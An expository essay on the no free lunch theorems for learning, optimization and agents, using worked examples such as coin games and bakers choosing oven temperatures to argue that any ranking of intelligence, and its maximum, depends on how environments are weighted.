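# No free lunch theorems and whether intelligence has a maximum independent of the environment

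## Agents, environments and average scores

No free lunch theorems show that all procedures for learning from examples or searching for good solutions perform equally well on average when all possible problems count the same. David Wolpert published the first, on learning, in the 1990s, and soon after published results on search with William Macready. Wolpert (2020) reports in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the paper on search had been cited more than 10,000 times by summer 2020.

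The theorems also bear on whether intelligence has a maximum independent of the environment. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A score for intelligence in this sense must combine results from many environments, and it depends on how much each one counts. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence rules out a single scale of intelligence with a fixed maximum.

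### Learners and optimizers

A learner is a procedure that takes observed examples and predicts unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and has to predict, using only the bowls of earlier days, whether it will be tasty. Over three days a learner can face seven situations: no earlier bowls, one bowl (good or bad), or two bowls (in four combinations). It makes one of two predictions in each, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible learners. Some look perverse, such as one that predicts a tasty bowl whatever has happened and one that always predicts the opposite of the last bowl. They still count, because a learner can be any rule that leads from data to a prediction, even one that isn't sensible.

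An optimizer chooses which points of an unknown function to evaluate in order to find a high value. For example, a baker might want the best oven temperature for a new loaf but can do only a few trial bakes. The unknown function takes a temperature and returns the quality of the bread, and each bake reveals one value. The optimizer is the baker's rule for picking the next temperature based on the loaves so far, such as going a little hotter as long as the bread improves, or picking at random. In Wolpert's definition, an optimizer never evaluates the same point twice, so a comparison between optimizers concerns only how they choose among untried points. The baker needs to find only one good temperature, whereas a learner given the same loaves would have to estimate the quality of the bread at every temperature.

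### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is a rule that maps everything seen so far to the next action. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards, and a reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round, before the coins settle, the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent and the guess is the action. The environment is the coins and whoever tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is one dollar or nothing.

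With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. Two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in 32 percent, so always guessing two earns more. A player who keeps count of the heads can discover this and switch.

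Learners and optimizers fit the same scheme. A learner's prediction is an action that is rewarded if it is correct, and an optimizer's trial bake is an action whose reward is the quality of the loaf. Formally, an agent π assigns a probability to each action, given the whole history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. An environment μ assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given the same kind of history. The definition doesn't restrict what goes on inside the agent, which could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

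Scoring an agent in a single environment requires deciding how much late rewards count compared with early ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with an agent that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer is ahead, with 936 against about 900. Legg and Hutter settle this by admitting only environments where the total reward over all time is at most 1. The sizes of the early and late rewards then determine how much speed matters, and the agent's score V(π, μ) is its expected total reward.

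### The weights

Suppose two players each play both the fair and the loaded version of the coin game, and each always makes the same guess. The first always guesses one, and averages 50 cents with fair coins and 32 cents with loaded coins. The second always guesses two, and averages 25 cents with fair coins and 64 cents with loaded coins. If both games count equally, the overall averages are 41 cents for the first player and 44.5 cents for the second. If the fair game carries nine tenths of the weight, the averages are about 48 and 29 cents.

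In general, an agent's overall score is a weighted sum of its scores in single environments:

S(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sum is over all the environments considered. The weights w(μ) are nonnegative and add up to 1, and together they form the environment weighting.

Wolpert derives a formula of the same form for optimizers. The probability that an optimizer reaches a given level of performance is a sum over all functions f. Each term multiplies a factor that depends only on how the optimizer behaves on f by P(f), the probability of meeting f, which depends only on the world. An optimizer therefore does well overall if it performs well on the functions it is likely to meet. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Researchers have put thousands of person-years into it, and the resulting algorithms presumably suit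 the instances the researchers care about. Few of them ever wrote down a P(f), but they implicitly chose one by choosing the problem.

Equal weights are possible when the number of environments is finite, but they are as much a choice as any other weights. They are impossible with infinitely many environments, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity and weights of zero would add up to zero. Legg and Hutter allow infinitely many environments, so they hold that some must weigh more than others.

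### Hume's problem and inductive bias

A natural way to set the weights would be to count how often each kind of environment has occurred so far. This assumes that future environments will resemble past ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume examined that kind of assumption in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

Hume points out that we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. He calls this "no less intelligible a proposition" than that it will. No number of past sunrises logically implies the next one. Hume then divides all reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can justify inferring future sunrises from past ones. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in geometry, establishes only what cannot be denied without contradiction. A change in the course of nature is not a contradiction, since we can clearly conceive of something that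 falls from the clouds and looks like snow, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. Reasoning from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to support that assumption is circular.

Philosophers still disagree about what Hume meant to conclude. Most have read him as denying that inferences from past to future have any justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* also describes a milder reading, due to Don Garrett and David Owen, in which Hume was making a psychological claim, that people infer the future from the past by custom or habit rather than by reasoning. The milder reading is enough here. Data and logic alone do not determine a prediction, so anyone who makes one has added an assumption.

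In machine learning, this addition is called inductive bias, a learner's preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Intelligence tests rely on it. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The four numbers are equally consistent with 10 and 58, so it is the test-taker's preference for simple rules that favours 10. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider the central lesson of machine learning to be that any mechanical procedure for drawing conclusions from data must have an inductive bias. Many standard methods get theirs from a model that the user supplies along with the data, such as the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

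A learner that tries to avoid bias by treating all possibilities alike can do so in more than one way, and the choice can greatly change its predictions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, imagine a sequence of one million 1s and ask whether the next digit will be 1 or 0. If every sequence of 0s and 1s is equally probable, both answers have probability one half, and the learner has learned nothing from a million observations. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead took every *proportion* of 1s to be equally probable at the start. His rule of succession follows from this assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for balls drawn from an urn: after n ones in N draws, the next draw is a one with probability (n + 1)/(N + 2). After a million 1s in a million draws, another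 1 is nearly certain, with probability 1,000,001/1,000,002.

Agents have the same difficulty. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying Yes and loses it by saying No. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on Yes, but in this game the questioner responds to a thirteenth Yes by shooting the player. A player who had not spotted the pattern might say No and survive. Legg and Hutter still call Yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. That seems right, but it depends on how much weight each possible game gets. The first twelve rounds are identical to those of a harmless game in which Yes always wins the note, so Yes is the better policy only if the harmless game gets sufficiently more weight than the lethal one.

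### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule. Turning that preference into weights requires a measure of simplicity. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. Comparing two strings of 32 binary digits illustrates the measure.

```
01010101010101010101010101010101
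11010001110010110000111010010111
```

A program for the patterned string can be "print 01 sixteen times". Unless the irregular string has some regularity that isn't obvious, a program for it has to contain the digits themselves. Using a pattern saves little space at this length, because the instruction to repeat also takes up room, but it saves far more for long strings. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros, which a very short program can produce with a loop. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than a trillion bits.

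Program length depends on the programming language, so the formal definition fixes a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and choosing one amounts to choosing a language. Changing the machine raises a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that lets the new machine run programs written for the old one. Legg and Hutter consider this amount small for reasonable machines. It hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but an interpreter of a few thousand bits is much longer than a 32-digit string, so which of the two strings above is simpler can depend on the machine.

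There is also no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program that outputs a string proves that the string is simple, but a string may still be simple even if a search finds no such program.

Environments have a Kolmogorov complexity too, because a program can describe the rule by which an environment produces observations and rewards. An environment can be simple but unpredictable. For example, "toss a fair coin each round" is a short rule, but the tosses follow no pattern. Complex environments can also be easy for an agent. Legg and Hutter describe one that takes a long program to specify, because its actions and observations are related in many complicated ways, but that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

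### Counting the strings that have short programs

Strings with short programs are rare, and one can show how rare by counting programs. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits. To shorten such a string by k bits is to find a program of at most n − k bits that outputs it. Programs are binary strings themselves, so the number of programs of that length or less is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

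Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of the 2^n strings of length n have a program of n−k bits or fewer. This fraction is less than 2^(1−k), which is fewer than one string in 500 for k = 10 and fewer than two in a million for k = 20. For example, there are about 4.3 billion strings of 32 binary digits, but only 8,191 possible programs of 12 bits or fewer. The bound on the fraction holds for every reference machine, though the choice of machine can change which strings have short programs.

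Weighting all strings equally therefore puts almost all of the weight on strings that no program can compress by much. Goldblum and colleagues observe that assuming uniformly drawn data in effect means assuming data from which learning is impossible. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, instead gives simpler environments more weight.

Under any one weighting, agents can be ranked by average score, with possible ties, and there is a maximum average score that any agent can reach. A different weighting may change both the ranking and the maximum. The question is whether there is a ranking of intelligences, and a highest possible intelligence, that does not depend on the weights.

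## What the no free lunch theorems prove and when they hold

The no free lunch theorems are proved by counting functions. The same kind of counting shows which weightings of those functions, besides the equal one, give every optimizer the same average performance.

### The proof for learners

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a puzzle. An unknown rule takes any whole number from 0 to 18 as input and gives a whole number from 0 to 18 as its answer. A learner has seen that input 4 gives 4, input 8 gives 8 and input 11 gives 11, and must predict the answer for input 0.

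Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and each could have any of the 19 answers, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Of these, 19^15, or about 15 quintillion, give 7 at input 0, because the answers at the other 15 inputs can still vary. The count is the same for every other answer, including 0, which most people would choose. If all functions are equally likely, each answer has probability 1/19, the same as before the learner observed anything.

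For the general proof, suppose there are n inputs, k possible answers and m observed inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each answer at any particular unobserved input. Any prediction there is therefore correct for exactly one in k of the functions that fit. This fraction doesn't depend on how the learner makes its prediction, so a careful statistical procedure and a random guess both have an average accuracy of 1/k. Because this holds for every set of observations, it also holds for the average over all functions.

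The answer 0 comes from the rule f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues compare it with a rival, the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19. The product is zero at inputs 4, 8 and 11, so the rival also fits the data, but it gives 9 at input 0. Although the rival looks contrived, allowing only a small family of rules doesn't necessarily exclude it, even though a small family has less room to fit data by accident. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a family of 361 rules that includes f(x) = x, but the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form a family of the same size that includes the rival. A learner confined to lines does well if the truth is f(x) = x and badly if it is the rival, while the reverse holds for a learner confined to those cubics.

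Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described the theorem as a conservation law: better-than-chance performance in some learning situations is balanced by an equal amount of worse-than-chance performance in others. A 1995 reply, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepts the law as true but objects to weighting all situations equally, arguing that the law matters only in a uniformly random universe.

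Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied the result to choosing between learners. The usual method is cross-validation, which sets aside some of the observed examples, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples set aside. Wolpert compared this with what he calls anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the most errors. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many functions as it does worse. This is because the examples set aside are also observed points, and when all functions are weighted equally, observed points give no information about unobserved ones.

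### Why only unseen points count

The tie between learners holds only for inputs they have not observed, so Wolpert measures a learner by its off-training-set error, which is its error on those inputs. In the puzzle with 19 inputs, suppose that the test question is equally likely to be any of the 19. A learner that remembers the three observed answers and guesses the rest is correct about 20 percent of the time. A learner that ignores the data is correct about 5 percent of the time, averaged over all functions. The difference comes entirely from memory, since neither learner does better than chance on the unobserved inputs.

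Leaving out the observed inputs isolates a learner's ability to predict outputs for new inputs, but it also means the theorem doesn't cover performance on inputs the learner has already seen. In a task where the same inputs keep recurring, a learner can get much of its score by remembering their outputs.

The tie also depends on how predictions are scored. So far a prediction has been either right or wrong. Now suppose that the answers are 0 and 1 and that the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. Under equal weights, a learner that predicts 0 or 1 at an unseen input has an average penalty of 1/2, because it is wrong half the time and each error has a penalty of 1. A learner that always predicts 1/2 has a penalty of 1/4 every time, so it does better. It does so by hedging, which requires no data. Wolpert (1995) noted that such differences exist, but also that every learner is equivalent,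 on average, to a randomized version of itself.

### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that, if all sequences of problems have equal weight, experience with earlier problems does not help a learner predict which function the next problem will have. Each complete function can be treated as a single answer, so there are k^n possible answers to the question of which function comes next. Even if the learner knows every earlier function in full, equally many of the possible sequences that fit this history continue with each of the k^n functions. Learning how to learn therefore fails in the same way as learning a single function.

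They also give a version with natural selection. In it, an infinite population of creatures are each born with one fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 answers. Each day, all the creatures face one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. On the fourth day the input is new. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 lives through that day, the same fraction as on the first day. Selection has removed creatures that fail on old inputs without making the rest any better at new ones. The survivors can do better than chance on new inputs only if the original population contained some functions more often than others.

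### The theorem for optimizers

An optimizer chooses its own points, and Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no way of choosing them is better than any other on average.

Let f be a function from n points to k possible values. An optimizer a evaluates m different points and obtains the values v₁, …, v_m in that order. The theorem is that for any two optimizers a and b, any m and any sequence of values,

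Σ P(v₁, …, v_m | f, m, a) = Σ P(v₁, …, v_m | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all k^n functions f. If an optimizer involves no randomness, each probability is 1 when the optimizer obtains that sequence on f and 0 when it doesn't. Each side then simply counts the functions on which the optimizer obtains the sequence.

The proof shows by induction on m, the number of evaluations, that exactly k^(n−m) functions yield any given values v₁, …, v_m. For m = 1, the optimizer has to choose its first point before it has received any values, and k^(n−1) functions have the value v₁ at whichever point it chooses. Now suppose the claim holds for m evaluations. The optimizer has received the same values on all k^(n−m) functions that yield v₁, …, v_m, so it has visited the same points and now moves to the same new point. The earlier values don't restrict the value there, so each of the k possible values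 occurs in an equal share of these functions, and k^(n−m−1) of them yield v₁, …, v_m, v_(m+1). No step refers to how the optimizer chooses its points. A randomized optimizer amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones, so it ties with them.

Over all functions, any measure of success that depends only on the values obtained has the same distribution for every optimizer, not just the same average. Such measures include the best value in ten evaluations and the number of evaluations needed to reach a target. Wolpert and Macready draw the counterintuitive conclusion that, over all functions, moving towards lower values is as good a way to find a maximum as moving towards higher ones.

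### Three temperatures and eight functions

The smallest interesting case fits in a table. A baker can set the oven to low, medium or high, and each setting gives either a good loaf (1) or a bad one (0). There are 2^3 = 8 possible functions. Three bakers look for a good loaf:

- Anna always tries low, then medium, then high.
- Ben always tries medium, then high, then low.
- Clara starts with medium. After a good loaf she goes to high, after a bad one to low, and she tries the remaining setting last.

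For each function, the table gives the sequence of loaves each baker gets, with the number of bakes up to the first good loaf in brackets.

| Low, medium, high | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 (none) | 000 (none) | 000 (none) |
| 001 | 001 (3) | 010 (2) | 001 (3) |
| 010 | 010 (2) | 100 (1) | 100 (1) |
| 011 | 011 (2) | 110 (1) | 110 (1) |
| 100 | 100 (1) | 001 (3) | 010 (2) |
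| 101 | 101 (1) | 011 (2) | 011 (2) |
| 110 | 110 (1) | 101 (1) | 101 (1) |
| 111 | 111 (1) | 111 (1) | 111 (1) |
| Total bakes | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Each column contains each of the eight sequences exactly once, because anyone who knows a baker's rule can work out the function from the loaves. If Clara's loaves were good, bad, good, then medium was good, so she went to high, which was bad, and then to low, which was good. Two different functions therefore can't give her the same sequence, and since there are eight functions and eight sequences, she must get each sequence once. Reacting to what she finds changes which function produces which sequence, but she still gets the same eight sequences overall.

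Although their totals are equal, the bakers do not win equally often. Ben is quicker than Anna on three functions, by one bake each time. Anna is quicker on two, by one bake on one of them and by two on the other (100). Wolpert and Macready call it a head-to-head difference when one optimizer sometimes beats another by a margin that the other never achieves in return. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid falling far behind would therefore have a reason to pick Anna, even if they weighted all eight functions equally. Wolpert and Macready add that very little was known about how common such differences are.

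### Sets that are closed under permutation

The bakers also tie within parts of the table. On the three functions with exactly one good setting, each baker needs six bakes in total, and on the three with two good settings, each needs four. Igel and Toussaint give the general formula in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If g of the n points are good, an optimizer needs on average (n + 1)/(g + 1) evaluations to find one. For three settings, this comes to an average of 2 bakes if one is good and 4/3 if two are.

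These groups are all closed under permutation, which means that reshuffling the inputs in any way gives back the same set of functions. Swapping the labels on the oven dial only turns 100, 010 and 001 into one another. The pair 100 and 010 is not closed, because a reshuffle can turn either of them into 001. The tie no longer holds for that pair, since Anna needs 1.5 bakes on average and a baker who starts at high and works down needs 2.5.

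Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 exactly which sets of functions give a no free lunch result. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) states their theorem for the case where all functions in a set have equal weight and all others have none. All optimizers then perform equally well on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

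If the set is closed, *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that even if an optimizer knew how many of the untested points had each value, every arrangement of those values over the points would still be equally likely. The evaluations so far therefore don't help it choose the next point. If the set is not closed, it contains some function f but lacks a reshuffled version g. Suppose one optimizer visits the points in a fixed order and another visits them in the correspondingly reshuffled order. The second then obtains on g the same sequence of values that the first obtains on f. Under a measure that gives a score of 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other, the first optimizer scores on f, while the second could score only on g, which isn't in the set.

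That last measure is artificial, and the condition is strict because it covers all measures, including artificial ones. Under a single measure, optimizers can tie on a set that isn't closed. Suppose loaves come in qualities 0, 1 and 2, and the only possible functions over low, medium and high are 210, 021 and 102. This set isn't closed, because it lacks the other three arrangements. Still, every baker who fixes the order in advance needs two bakes on average to find the best loaf. A baker who starts at low and reacts to the result needs only 5/3 bakes on average, because quality 2 means she is done, quality 0 means the best setting is medium, and quality 1 means it is high. Everitt and colleagues observe that this happens with several common measures, where optimizers with a fixed order all perform the same and only one that responds to its results can do better.

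### Unequal weights

Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem from equal weights on a closed set to arbitrary weights. All optimizers tie on every measure if and only if any two functions that are reshuffled versions of each other have the same weight. For the bakers, 100, 010 and 001 must weigh the same, and so must 011, 101 and 110. The tie doesn't depend on how much weight each group gets or how much goes to 000 and 111.

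This makes the tie between optimizers more robust than the tie between learners. Laplace assumed that every proportion of 1s is initially equally probable. With three oven settings, this splits the weight equally among functions with zero, one, two and three good settings, so the function 111 alone gets a quarter. Functions that are reshufflings of each other still have equal weight, so all optimizers tie. But a learner that has observed two good loaves should predict that the third will be good, which has probability 3/4. The data therefore help a learner predict, but they don't help a baker choose a setting, because they change the prospects of all the remaining settings equally.

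A person who knows only that the world has some structure, and therefore that the weights are unequal, still has no reason to prefer one optimizer to another. Wolpert and Macready make this point by averaging a second time, over all possible weightings. By symmetry, this average is the equal weighting again, so all optimizers tie.

### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. Two functions can turn into each other by reshuffling exactly when each value occurs equally often in both. The functions therefore fall into groups according to how often each value occurs, and a set is closed if it consists of whole groups. With n points and k values there are C(n + k − 1, n) groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The share of nonempty sets of functions that are closed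 is therefore

(2^C(n+k−1, n) − 1) / (2^(k^n) − 1).

For the oven there are C(4, 3) = 4 groups, with zero, one, two or three good settings. They combine into 2^4 − 1 = 15 closed sets, out of 2^8 − 1 = 255 nonempty sets, or about 6 percent. With four settings the share is 31 out of 65,535, or less than 0.05 percent. With eight it is about 4 × 10^−75.

These numbers may be weaker evidence against broad use of the theorem than they seem. The share treats every set of functions as equally likely, and the theorem's critics reject the same kind of equal weighting when it is applied to functions themselves. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge this problem and ask what would follow if the few closed sets were the important ones. Average scores also change only gradually as the weights change, so a weighting that almost satisfies the condition leaves the optimizers almost tied.

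The same paper has a more informative result for cases where some points are neighbours, as low and medium are on the dial. If values at neighbouring points always differ by less than the largest difference found anywhere in the set, the set can't be closed. For example, if loaf quality may rise as 0, 1, 2 but never jumps by 2 between neighbouring settings, the set lacks the reshuffled function 0, 2, 1. So a mild assumption of smoothness breaks the exact tie, though it doesn't determine which optimizer gains or by how much. The theorem doesn't establish whether real problems are smooth in this way, which is an empirical question.

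### The worst-case theorem

Textbooks also use the name "no free lunch theorem" for a different result, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) for questions with two possible answers. For any learner that gets m examples, where m is less than half the number of inputs, there is a task on which the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of getting at least 1/8 of the questions wrong, even though some function answers them all correctly. A learner that always predicts with that function, whatever the data, makes no errors on the same task.

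The proof uses tasks that draw their questions from 2m fixed inputs with equal probability. The m examples cover at most half of these inputs. Averaged over all 2^(2m) functions on the inputs, the learner is wrong half of the time on the rest, so its average overall error rate is at least 1/4. The average error rate must therefore be at least 1/4 on some particular function. On that function, the error rate can't be below 1/8 more than 6/7 of the time. If it were, then even with every answer wrong in the remaining cases, the average would be less than 6/7 · 1/8 + 1/7 · 1 = 1/4.

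This theorem uses no weights, so it holds whether or not one accepts equal weighting. However, it is a much weaker claim about how learners rank. It shows that no learner succeeds on every task, but learners may fail on different tasks, and those tasks may matter very little. If one learner's failures carry a billionth of the total weight and another's carry half, both satisfy the worst-case theorem, but their average scores are far apart. Only the averaged theorem, which assumes equal weights, implies that all learners have the same average score.

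### What the theorems leave out

Wolpert and Macready leave repeated evaluations out of the count because many practical algorithms keep no record of the points they have evaluated and return to them, which complicates comparisons. In the oven example, if one of the three settings is good, a baker who never repeats a setting needs two bakes on average, while a baker who picks at random from all three each time needs three. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms which revisit points break the condition of closure under permutation. So some optimizers are better than others over all functions in one respect, which is that they avoid repeating evaluations.

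Wolpert and Macready also exclude running time from their results. Under equal weights, an optimizer that calculates for a week before each evaluation ties with one that picks an untried point at random, so the random one is better if computing time matters at all. They also exclude methods that use information about a problem beyond the values of the complete solutions they try. Branch and bound, for example, uses partial solutions to discard many complete ones without evaluating them. In the travelling salesman problem, it can rule out every tour that begins with a very long detour, whereas the optimizers covered by the theorem learn only the length of each complete tour they try.

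Functions may also change during the search. Wolpert and Macready proved a second theorem for this case, which averages over all the one-to-one ways a function might change from one evaluation to the next. Apart from the first evaluation, all optimizers tie again. They may not tie if the pattern of change is fixed. Suppose all functions weigh the same and the oven dial slips by one notch after every bake. A baker who moves the dial one notch in the same direction keeps baking at the same true temperature and gets the same loaf each time, so she has one chance in two of a good loaf within two bakes. A baker who turns the dial the other way tries two different temperatures and has three chances in four. The change in this example doesn't depend on what the baker does, but it can for an agent whose actions alter its environment.

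Finally, the theorems assume finitely many points and values. Wolpert and Macready note that any search on a digital computer meets this assumption, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The continuous case is different because there is no obvious way to weight all functions on a continuous range of temperatures equally. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud argued in *Continuous Lunches Are Free!* (2007) that search algorithms do not all perform equally well on average in this case. Everitt and colleagues say more cautiously that whether free lunches appear depends on how one extends the theorem.

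### A test from 2026

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked the theorem by testing all 24 fixed orders of visiting four points on all 16 functions from those points to {0,1}. The goal was to find a 0, and an order that never found one counted as needing all four evaluations. Every order needed exactly 30 evaluations over the 16 functions. Each averaged 0.71 on a scale where success at the first evaluation is 1 and success at the last is 0. The orders differed widely on single functions, as the theorem allows. The test covered only orders fixed in advance, like Anna's and Ben's, and not rules that react to the values they find, like Clara's.

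Sroka then built two further benchmarks by adding and subtracting the 16 functions, and reports that the orders no longer tied. He interprets this as a local violation of the theorem, but the example he highlights doesn't support that. He reports that one order needs four evaluations on a function called f14 but only three on f5 + f10. He defines that sum point by point, so it is the same function as f14, and an order can't need both three and four evaluations on one function. The three appears to come from adding the order's counts on f5 and f10, which are one and two. Likewise, f4 − f3 is the same function as f2, yet its scores in the benchmark differ from those of f2. The new scores therefore come from arithmetic on the old scores, not from searches on new functions.

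Sroka's larger trials, with 10 to 100 points, do show real differences between orders. At 30 points, the best and worst orders were 22 to 30 percentage points apart. But these trials used at most 50 functions, all from three chosen classes, and the 100-point trials used one from each class. Such small samples are far from closed under permutation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a tie.

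## Why a ranking and a maximum depend on how environments are weighted

An agent's actions can change what happens next, so the theorems about learners and optimizers don't automatically apply to agents. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves a no free lunch theorem for agents.

### A no free lunch theorem for agents

Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states and a table that lists, for every state and action, the next state, an observation and a reward. The agent receives the observation and the reward but cannot see the state directly. The agent's score in one machine is a weighted average of its rewards over a fixed number of rounds. Machines with the same number of states count equally, but weights can differ between sizes, so large machines can count for more than small ones.

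These assumptions alone do not make agents tie. Suppose a machine has one state and two levers, and each lever always gives the same reward, either 0 or 1. There are four such machines. Over two rounds, an agent that always pulls the left lever averages 0.5 per round across the four machines. An agent that starts on the left and switches only if it gets 0 averages 0.625. An agent that starts on the left and switches only if it gets 1 averages 0.375. The second agent does best because a lever that gave 1 in the first round gives 1 again in the second.

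Hibbard therefore adds the condition that a machine can never be in the same state twice. Wolpert's ban on repeated evaluations has the same purpose for optimizers.

Now suppose the lever machine is in state 1 in the first round and state 2 in the second, whichever lever the agent pulls. The levers can pay differently in the two states, so the table contains four payments and there are 16 possible machines. Whatever the agent observes in the first round, each lever pays in the second round in half of the machines that fit the observation. Every agent therefore averages 0.5, including the one that stays with a lever that pays.

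The general proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward they give for one action in one state. For any two possible rewards, such as 0 and 1, every machine that gives one has a partner that gives the other. The two machines behave identically until the agent reaches that state, so in any given round the agent is equally likely to be in that state and take that action with either machine. Because the state never recurs, the agent can't have learned earlier which reward it will get. The two rewards are therefore equally common, and the same holds for any two rewards, for every action, state and round. Even if the agent can steer the machine into one state rather than another, it gains nothing by doing so. Its expected reward in each round and its overall score both equal the plain average of the possible rewards. Hibbard concludes that "all agents have the same measured intelligence".

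### The second law and the equal weights

Hibbard concedes that the no-repeat condition may look artificial, but argues that the physical universe satisfies it. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which would make it a finite-state machine with at most 2^(10^90) states. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases. As long as an irreversible process is happening somewhere, entropy keeps rising, so the universe never returns to the same state.

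This argument supports the condition that states never repeat, but not the equal weights, and the condition excludes less than it seems to. Adding a clock to any environment makes its states unrepeatable, because the time becomes part of the state. In four of the 16 two-round machines, each lever pays the same in both rounds. These four never repeat a state, yet they behave just like the four one-state machines, and the agent that stays with a paying lever again averages 0.625 on them. It averages about 0.46 on the other twelve and 0.5 over all 16. The tie therefore requires equal weights as well as unrepeatable states, and a universe that never repeats exactly can still be highly predictable.

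Hibbard also traces the problem to the weights. Under his weighting, an environment's past behaviour gives no information about its future, and he concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Program length can supply such weights, but he does not think it is enough by itself, because some reference machines let a single environment dominate the score. He also wondered whether some reference machine would make all agents score nearly the same on universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later constructed one on which all agents tie if only a fixed number of rounds count.

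Hibbard's own proposal is to write the environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with limits on their length and with numbers as actions and observations. People never meet exactly the same situation twice, so they learn from similar ones, and numbers can be similar in more ways than arbitrary symbols can. In short numerical programs, as in much of the physical world, a small change in an action also tends to produce a small change in the result. Hibbard is less sure that simple environments should count for more, because a long program poses a harder problem and so arguably deserves more weight. He bases the choice on how well a weighting "abstracts from our world", so a measure of intelligence depends partly on a judgement about what the world is like.

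### Two agents in two environments

Weights matter even when no theorem forces a tie. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in a first environment and 0.2 in a second, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the first environment has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, their overall scores are

S(A) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

S(B) = 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.2w

The two are equal at w = 4/9. B ranks first below that weight, and A ranks first above it. The last column of the table gives the average score if someone who knew the environment always chose the better agent for it.

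| Weight on the first environment | A | B | Higher of the two | Better agent sent to each environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 4/9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The best score the pair can offer falls from 0.6 to 0.51 and then rises to 0.9, although neither agent has changed.

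Majumdar (2026) makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Relativity of AGI*. The paper defines AGI by a list of requirements, one of which is to succeed on tasks that together carry at least a set share of the total weight. An agent can meet the requirements under one weighting and fail them under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly.

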